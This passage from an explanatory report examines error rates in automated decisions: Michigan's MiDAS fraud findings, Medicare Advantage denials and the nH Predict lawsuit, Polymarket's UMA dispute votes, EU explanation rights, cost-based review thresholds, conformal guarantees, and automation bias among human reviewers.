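Published figures for MiDAS's error rate range from 44% to 93%, mainly because they cover different cases. The earliest comes from the Michigan Auditor General's audit, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016). According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the auditors found that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of the fraud cases that reached them. The other 92% includes cases that the judges modified or sent back, so it doesn't measure how many people were innocent.

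The 93% figure comes from the agency's own later review. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that the agency overturned 93% of 22,427 findings, and the Associated Press (2017) specifies that the computer had decided these cases. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) credits the figure to the Auditor General, apparently by mistake.

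The figure of about 70% is from the final review, which covered every fraud penalty from the period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes this review. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the total number of reversals, 43,928.

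| Cases | Number | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud cases that reached a judge | Not given | 92% |
| First review, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, with some involvement of an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% and 85% figures both cover decisions made by the computer alone. If the final review included all the cases from the first, the agency reversed about 75% of the other computer-only cases. The 70% figure is lower because it also includes cases in which staff took part. Staff could decide cases too, but they used the same logic trees, which may be why so many of those findings were also reversed.

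A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed may still have been overpaid. In most of the final review's reversals, people had received too much but had not intended fraud. The output "fraud" was still false, and the penalty was still a false trigger, though the state could fairly ask for the overpayment back. Other reversals reflect missing evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives averaged wages as the reason for 72% of the reversals made by then in cases with some staff involvement. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't do, so some of the reversed findings may have been true.

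The final review also allows a rare measurement of how well appeals detected false findings. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The review then reversed 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have exposed only about 10% of the findings that were eventually overturned.

The appeals did provide a warning. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, and the judges' figure of 8% was public by February 2016, a year and a half before the final review. An agency that tracked both numbers from the start would have had good reason to examine the cases that nobody appealed.

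The remedy came late for the people accused. The state set aside $20.8 million for refunds, but Democrats in the state legislature complained that this left out court costs and late-payment penalties. Their leader in the state senate said that families had gone bankrupt.

### Appeals against Medicare refusals

A similar problem of interpretation arises in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Medicare Advantage insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning that they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the 2024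 appeals succeeded at least in part.

Of the 11.5% of refusals that were appealed, 80.7% were overturned, so successful appeals amount to only 9.3% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). Nobody re-examined the 88.5% that were not appealed. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to 97.8%, if every one was wrong.

To narrow the range, one has to know how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong refusal than a correct one. Call this ratio *k*, and let *o* be the share of appeals that succeed. If appeals always reach the right result, then

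share of refusals that are wrong = o / (o + k × (1 − o))

| Wrong refusals are... | Share of all refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| as likely to lead to an appeal as correct ones (k = 1) | 81% |
| 5 times as likely (k = 5) | 46% |
| 20 times as likely (k = 20) | 17% |

All three rows produce the same 80.7% success rate. A high *k* is plausible if doctors appeal only when they have strong evidence, and a low one if the decision to appeal depends mostly on whether a patient has the energy or a relative who can help. These are guesses, and estimating *k* reliably would still require a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

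Appeals don't always reach the right result, either. An insurer might give in because a dispute would cost more than the treatment. An appeal may also overturn a refusal that was reasonable on the evidence at the time, because the doctor has since sent a document that was missing from the original request. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in the staff-involved cases followed new information from the claimant.

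Differences between insurers are equally hard to interpret. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, which uses newer data, puts the overall success rate of appeals at 67%. According to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*, Centene overturned 93% of the refusals that patients appealed, and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. Centene may make more mistakes, or it may be more willing to correct them, in which case it could be the better insurer.

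None of these figures separates refusals based on an AI model from those made by people. The best-known dispute about a model concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. Insurers scrutinise this kind of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that 95% of Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, and that such a stay cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023.

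In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool. Their complaint, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, alleges that the company used nH Predict's estimates to override doctors and end payment too early. It claims that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned, treats this as the error rate, and adds that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the predictions were accurate.

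Together, the two figures in the complaint are weak evidence of the model's error rate. If 0.2% of refusals are appealed and 90% of those appeals succeed, the successful appeals cover fewer than 1 in 500 refusals. The low appeal rate does support the criticism that a company could rely on a very inaccurate model for a long time without having to correct many of its outputs.

Giving patients more specific reasons for denials might increase the number of useful appeals. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports that since January 2026 federal rules have required insurers to give a specific reason each time they refuse prior authorization. If an insurer cites only "medical necessity", the patient has to guess what to dispute, but if it writes that she can walk 50 metres unaided, she can dispute that and a doctor can check it in a minute.

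### Paying people to object

Appeals rely on the person who suffered the loss. An optimistic oracle offers money to anyone who exposes a false answer. UMA's version, which settles most bets on Polymarket, works as follows in Wen and colleagues' description:

1. Someone proposes an answer, such as "cancelled", and deposits a bond.
2. A challenge period of fixed length begins. If nobody objects before it ends, the contract accepts the answer as true.
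3. A challenger can object by depositing a bond as well. On Polymarket, a new proposal often follows, and if nobody challenges that one, it settles the matter.
4. If the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's digital token vote on the answer, with more weight for those who have staked more tokens.

Whether a challenge pays depends on the amounts. Suppose the challenger's bond *B* is $500, and preparing the challenge costs *c* = $20. If the vote goes her way, she gets the bond back plus a reward *R* of $250 from the proposer's bond. Otherwise she loses her bond. If *q* is the probability that she wins the vote, her average gain is

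q × R − (1 − q) × B − c

This is positive only if *q* is greater than (B + c) / (B + R), which is 520/750, or about 69%. A passenger who would also receive her $300 payout can add that to the reward, so a challenge is worthwhile for her if *q* is above 520/1,050, or about 50%. But she needs $500 to spare in order to claim the $300. Also, *q* is the chance that the voters will agree with her, which may differ from the chance that she is right.

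A stranger also has to find a false answer. Suppose checking a flight costs $1 and a challenge to a false answer always succeeds, for a gain of $230 after costs. Checking then pays only if more than 1 answer in 230 is false. Half of the insurer's payouts are false, so strangers would check them. Only 4 of its 9,608 refusals are false, and checking them would earn a stranger about 10 cents per dollar spent, so exposing the false refusals would still depend on the passengers. The more accurate an oracle is, the less reason anyone has to check its answers, and the longer a rare false answer can go unnoticed.

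Like MiDAS, an optimistic oracle treats silence as agreement. Silence is much better evidence on a busy prediction market than it was in Michigan. Traders follow the question and lose money if the answer is false, whereas many of the accused in Michigan didn't know that anyone had asked them anything. If an insurer copied this design for claims that few people follow, silence would be weaker evidence, closer to what it was in Michigan.

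### Disputed markets and the people who vote on them

By October 2025, traders had challenged an answer in 558 (0.4%) of the 140,582 Polymarket events that Wen and colleagues retrieved. Disputed markets had a total trading volume of about $972 million, and almost a third of them concerned sports.

DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final ruling in 89.6% of the 259 settled disputes and disagreed in the other 27. Even when a model gave the same answer every time, that answer did not always match the ruling. OpenAI's gpt-4o-search-preview gave the same answer in all three runs for 223 markets but matched only 185 rulings, so it must have disagreed with the ruling all three times in at least 38 markets. The researchers suggest that such models could help settle disputes without replacing the people who vote.

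Even the best model was little better than guessing at predicting disputes from a market's rules. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged about 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the others. If those rates held across all of Polymarket, where disputes are rare, only about 1 in 150 flagged markets would be disputed. An oracle therefore can't use such a model to choose a few answers for closer inspection and accept the rest.

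The market on Volodymyr Zelensky's suit shows a limit of any vote. Nobody disputed what he wore to the NATO summit, but people disagreed about whether a dark jacket and trousers are a suit if they don't match and there is no tie. Traders proposed both "yes" and "no", and others challenged both answers. The token holders settled the bets by voting "no", but it is hard to say they discovered a fact. The 89.6% therefore measures agreement with the voters, not accuracy.

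Some traders claimed that a few large token holders had decided the outcome. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected accusations of manipulation. Wen and colleagues warn that a small group could sway results if voting power is concentrated or few people vote. However, they did not compare how people voted with how those people bet, so their study can't settle the dispute.

Suppose a token holder will win $100,000 if the answer is "yes", and her votes raise the chance of a "yes" by five percentage points. Voting "yes" is worth $5,000 to her on average, whatever she believes the true answer is. A $200 penalty for voting with the losing side would not change her vote, and she pays it only if "yes" loses. An oracle could exclude voters with a stake in the outcome, but it would need to know who they are, and one person can hold tokens and bets in separate anonymous accounts. An insurer could more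 easily appoint an arbitrator who holds none of its policies or shares.

### The right to a reason in EU law

European law gives people some of what the Michigan claimants lacked. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly consented or if a law permits it. In the first two cases, the person can contest the decision, give her own view and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

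These rights would be easy to avoid if they covered only the last step of a decision. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. But the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A company that supplies a source model can therefore owe an explanation even when someone else's decision rule acts on the output, provided that the output concerns a person and largely determines the result.

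In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the agency had used and how, in a form she could understand, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that an agency could explain how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or a regulator, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

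Even if a model is opaque, the agency can tell a customer which item in her data would have changed the result, because it can change one item at a time and run the model again. If she learns that she would have passed without an unpaid bill from 2022, and she never had such a bill, she knows what to contest. The explanation helps less when the data are right and the model draws a false conclusion from them, because the customer then has no wrong entry to correct.

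Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness or the price of life and health insurance, but not flight insurance. People who think such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part.

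Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to the uses that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system and will probably have little effect before December 2027.

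The AI Act might not cover a system like MiDAS, because the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and MiDAS's logic trees seem to fit that description. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so a European claimant accused on the basis of fixed rules would have to rely on its Articles 15 and 22.

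## When should an output be allowed to act without review?

Appeals and challenges usually begin after a false output has done some harm. An insurer can also escalate a case before it acts on the output. Choosing which outputs to hold is difficult because reviews cost money and delay payments that are due. C. K. Chow studied this choice for classifiers that may decline to classify a case (the *reject option*), and in 1970 he described the tradeoff between errors and rejections under the best rule.

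### The review threshold

Let *p* be the chance that an output is false, *L* the loss if the insurer acts on it anyway, and *C* the cost of a review. Acting at once costs p × L on average. If reviewers always find the truth, a review costs only C. The insurer should therefore review when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a review costs $15 and a false payout costs $300, the threshold for review is a 15/300, or 5%, chance that the payout is false. Half of the insurer's payouts are false, so unless it can tell the suspicious ones from the others, it should review all 392. That would cost $5,880 and prevent $58,800 in false payouts.

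Whether to review refusals depends on whose losses the insurer counts. Suppose a false refusal costs a stranded passenger $1,500, because she can't afford a hotel or a new ticket. The threshold for a $15 review is then 15/1,500, or 1%. Only 4 of the 9,608 refusals are false (0.04%), so reviewing all of them isn't worthwhile. Even a group of 608 suspicious refusals with three false ones, as in the audit example, has an error rate of only 0.5%. But if the insurer could look up a flight automatically for 50 cents, the threshold would fall to 0.033%, and it should check every refusal. An insurer that counts only its own money would never check refusals, because each false one saves it $300.

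The insurer doesn't need to know *p* exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies, so a payout with a 1% chance of error and one with a 4% chance get the same treatment. But large errors in the estimates matter. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly with badly estimated probabilities and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A poorly calibrated confidence score therefore can't simply replace *p*.

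The cost of review can also vary from case to case, and the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) accounts for this. If checking a flight at a remote airport costs $40, the threshold for that payout is 13%. An insurer with too few reviewers also needs to limit the share of cases it holds for review. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping that share below a set value.

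Reviewers make mistakes too. If they catch a share *d* of the false outputs they see, a review prevents a loss of only d × p × L on average, and the threshold becomes

p > C / (d × L)

With d = 60%, the threshold is 15 / (0.6 × 300), or 8.3%. If the reviewers also wrongly stop 1% of the correct payouts, and each of those mistakes costs $1,500, the threshold rises to about 15%. So the worse the reviewers are, the fewer cases the insurer should send them, although it might do better to improve the reviews.

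### Automation and accuracy

Suppose the insurer has a good suspicion score and uses it to sort the 392 payouts into four groups:

| Suspicion | Payouts | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 140 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Low | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| High | 52 | 35 | 67% |
| Very high | 160 | 155 | 97% |

It can then compare how much to automate, assuming for now that reviewers make no mistakes:

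| Paid without review | Share automated | Share of automatic payouts that are false | Cost of reviews and false payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | $5,880 |
| Very low suspicion | 36% | 0.7% | $4,080 |
| Very low and low | 46% | 3.3% | $4,980 |
| All except very high | 59% | 17.7% | $14,700 |
| All | 100% | 50% | $58,800 |

The cheapest choice is to automate only the 140 least suspicious payouts. The 5% threshold applies to each payout, and the 40 payouts with low suspicion have an error rate of 12.5%. Reviewing these 40 costs $600 and prevents losses of $1,500. Automating them would therefore cost more than reviewing them, even though the average error rate across all 180 payouts would be only 3.3%.

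Plotting the error rate against the share of cases held back gives a curve. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the slope of this curve at any point equals the threshold there, and that holding back more cases brings diminishing returns. In the example, reviewing the 160 most suspicious payouts catches 155 errors, while reviewing the 140 least suspicious catches one.

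Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review a system needs to reach a given reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Kota's strictest rule for combining three models would have left 53% of questions to people.

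### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The insurer has to estimate these error rates from a limited number of verified payouts, and a cut-off that suits those payouts may do worse on new ones. *Conformal* methods use verified cases to choose a cut-off with a stated guarantee. They work with any score, but the insurer has to hold back more cases if the score is poor.

The best-known version, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers. The insurer takes *n* verified flights and, for each, scores how badly the right answer fits the model's output. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as a cutoff, where α is the error rate it will accept. With 99 flights and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th score. For a new flight, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. The set has at least a 90%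 chance of containing the right answer, averaged over flights.

The insurer could pay whenever the set contains only "cancelled". But the guarantee covers all flights, and the insurer's model is already right about 98% of them while half of its payouts are false. The insurer needs a limit on errors among the outputs it acts on, which researchers call *selective prediction*. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, and Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describe procedures that work roughly like this:

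1. Choose an error limit α, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it, such as 10%.
2. Verify a random sample of payouts and record the suspicion score of each.
3. Start with a strict cut-off. Count the payouts it would release (*n*) and the false ones among them (*k*).
4. Calculate an upper limit U on the true error rate. The Clopper–Pearson formula sets U to the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. If the true error rate were U, a sample would contain *k* or fewer errors only with probability δ.
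5. If U is no higher than α, try the next looser cut-off. Stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed.

With 400 verified payouts and a very good suspicion score, the results might be:

| Payouts released | False | Observed error rate | Upper limit U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 3.8% |
| 150 | 3 | 2% | 4.4% |
| 200 | 8 | 4% | 6.4% |

The insurer would use the cut-off that releases 150, although the observed error rate for 200 is also below 5%. There is then at most a 10% chance that an unlucky sample has led it to choose a cut-off with a true error rate above 5%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its cut-offs on separate data but explicitly claims no such guarantee.

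The guarantee applies to the average over all released payouts, so it doesn't rule out a group with a much higher error rate, like the 40 payouts with low suspicion. Among related methods, conformal risk control limits the expected loss, while COIN, with high probability, limits the error rate among accepted answers, according to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026). *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such differences concern what each method controls and don't rank the guarantees by strength.

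If a model is wrong too often, any method must hold some outputs back for review. Kotte shows that if a share μ of all outputs is false, and at most a share α of the released outputs may be false, the insurer must hold back at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all outputs. For payouts, μ is 50% and α is 5%, so the insurer must hold back at least 47%. Only 196 of the 392 payouts are correct, so even with a perfect ranking the insurer can release at most 206 before false ones exceed 5% of those released.

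Kotte tested six open-weight language models on eight datasets, in 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit. With error limits of up to 20%, the procedure found a usable cut-off in only 51 to 80 combinations, depending on how it calculated U. In the main run, every cut-off it found kept the error rate within the limit on new test data. The models' average error rates were between 42% and 62% on three of the four kinds of task, so the procedure could almost never meet a 10% limit on those tasks.

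### How changing conditions break the guarantee

The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the verified ones. Suppose the insurer uses a detector that stops 90% of false payouts and 10% of correct ones. During a strike that grounds 20% of flights, 0.9% of the payouts the detector releases are false. In an ordinary month the figure is 10%, and in a calm month with cancellations at 0.2% it is 53%. The error rates of the model and the detector are the same in all three periods, but if the insurer certified a cut-off during the strike, the share of released payouts that are false would later rise far above the certified level.

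Salem and colleagues tested a milder change, in which the mix of easy and hard questions shifted. With a single cut-off, the error rate for at least one group exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate cut-offs for each group kept two of the three models within the limit on one set of questions, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, they either declined every question or still exceeded the limit slightly.

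Adjusting the cut-off as results come in helps with gradual change. In one of Kotte's tests, it reduced the number of combinations that exceeded the limit from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25. When he calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, however, 14 of 16 cases exceeded the limit with or without adjustment. This was a severe test, since the models' error rates on the new data were at least 40% and the limit was 10%.

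Kotte also proves that if the insurer learns the truth only about outputs it releases, no method that releases anything can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change. This is the selective labels problem again. A monitor that also received the truth about held outputs stayed within the limit in all 16 cases, partly because it held back more. The insurer should therefore record what reviewers find about held payouts, including those that were correct.

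### Do reviewers catch the errors?

All of this assumes that reviewers will notice false outputs. People often follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings was lower when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, falling from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

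Reviewers can still be misled by false outputs after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other half.

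Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the result.

Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI system's output, but had chosen them themselves and planted errors. The workers caught 82% of simple mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what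 counted.

An insurer's reviewers might likewise spot that a notice is about flight 481 instead of 418, but miss that the policy excludes flights that leave a day late. If Beck and colleagues' rates applied, the review threshold would be about 6% for confused digits and 16% for mistakes about the rules. A lawyer might be a better reviewer for mistakes about the rules.

Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they reported an error. They reported fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was about the same as the other workers' (68% compared with 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no consistent effect. People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors.

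One remedy is to hide an unreliable output and let the person decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people then decide as they would have without AI. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. A model scored each possible cause. For some clinicians, the researchers hid all the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

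| On conditions the model mostly got wrong | Clinician alone | Model's score shown | Model's score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, as a share of cases that needed none | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of cases that needed one | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. A reviewer at the insurer could similarly take a hold on a payout as a hint to refuse it.

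### Arrangements that help

The most obvious improvement is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. Wrong advice still led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while right advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the advice was right in many of the 560 assessments.

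*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research on how people check AI recommendations. Withholding the recommendation or requiring an initial judgement reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, but three versions of these measures failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In another series of studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This finding favours showing the reviewer one relevant sentence from a notice over a long account of the model's reasoning.

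Evidence that seems to support a false output can still lead reviewers to abandon their initial judgement. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at a language model's answer and its sources, and then revise their answers if they wished. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

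When the model was wrong and the physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and questions with a convincing source for a wrong answer may simply be harder. But the noon notice is this kind of source, because it does list flight 418 as cancelled.

Reviewers therefore need evidence that the model didn't select. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effect of checking by having an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compare figures in draft reports with companies' financial statements. The reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may check less thoroughly, but the insurer can require a lookup in the airport's records.

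Warnings can direct attention to the right cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, but the trial can't separate the effects of the two additions. The traffic light would be less useful for an error that all the models share.

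Seeing a failure may make reviewers more careful only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked an AI agent's work, some of which contained errors without visible signs. They fixed 12 of 24 such errors right after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training and auditing a sample of the outputs they approve. Mixing known-wrong cases into the normal workload would also let the insurer measure *d*, the share of errors its reviewers catch.

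### How layers combine

Suppose one detector misses 20% of false payouts and the insurer adds another that also misses 20%. If their errors are independent and either can hold a payout back, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second detector misses half of the errors that the first one missed, together they miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Of the insurer's 196 false payouts, about 8 would get through in the first case and 20 in the second. To find out which figure is closer, the insurer has to test the second detector on errors that the first one missed.

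False alarms add up as well. If each detector independently holds back 5% of correct payouts, together they hold back nearly 10%. Holding back a payout only when both detectors flag it would reduce this to 0.25%, but would miss 36% of the false payouts.

Merging several scores may add little if they all come from the same model's answers. Kotte combined measures such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. The average AUROC rose by only 0.004, and the merged score never produced a usable cut-off where all the individual scores had failed.

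When a reviewer examines only the flagged payouts, a false payout is stopped only if the detector flags it and the reviewer recognises it. If the detector flags 80% of false payouts and the reviewer recognises 60% of those, together they stop 48% of all false payouts. Improving detection to 96% would raise this to 58%. Raising the reviewer's rate to 90% with the original detector would raise it to 72%.

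*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated staff review of AI-flagged food-stamp cases, with and without ordinary reviews, in American states and other jurisdictions. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect and staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target. Perfect detection of those errors raised the number to 21. With detection still at 60%, adding ordinary reviews, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number from 17 to 25. These results depend on assumed success rates, including that staff correct 80% of real flagged errors.

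### Delay, caps and defaults

Sometimes the easiest way to review an output is to wait for better evidence. At three in the afternoon the insurer may have only the noon notice, but by evening the airport's records will show whether flight 418 left. The delay means a stranded passenger has to pay for a hotel herself. A challenge period imposes the same delay, but it catches errors only if someone checks the output during that time.

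The insurer has more reason to wait for review when it can't undo a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise AI agents while the agents operate, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch costly or irreversible errors. If the insurer can recover 80% of the money it pays by mistake, a false payout costs $60, and the review threshold rises from 5% to 25%. For a blockchain payment that it can't recover, the threshold stays at 5%.

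The insurer could also split the payment, sending $50 at once for a meal and a taxi and the remaining $250 after the airport's records confirm the cancellation. The threshold for reviewing the $50 is 15/50, or 30%, so many passengers would get some money immediately.

A cap limits the damage from errors that affect many cases at once. If the insurer pays at most 20 claims a day automatically, a falsified airline feed can cost it no more than $6,000 a day. But valid claims from a storm would also exceed the cap, which would delay payments when the most passengers need them. The insurer could have extra reviewers on call, or raise the cap once a second source confirms the storm.

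Finally, the insurer has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a case in time. For a passenger who is due money, leaving the payout on hold has the same effect as refusing it. In the example with four groups, the insurer holds 252 payouts, of which 195 are false and 57 are correct. If reviewers never reach them, the 57 passengers lose $85,500 between them. Paying everyone would have done less harm, since the false payouts total $58,500.

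The same costs suggest a better default. Paying a false claim costs $300 and refusing a valid one costs $1,500, so without a review the insurer should pay if

p × 300 < (1 − p) × 1,500

which holds as long as *p* is below 83%. When time runs out, it should therefore pay the claims with low and high suspicion and refuse only those with very high suspicion, of which 97% are false. It should also tell those passengers that nobody has reviewed their claims, because five of them are due the money.

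When acting on a model's output would take something away from a person, waiting for review protects that person. A welfare agency can keep paying a claimant whom a model has flagged for fraud until a reviewer decides, then demand the money back if the finding is true, though some of it will be lost. Michigan's agency instead collected the money in its automated cases before any person had examined them.
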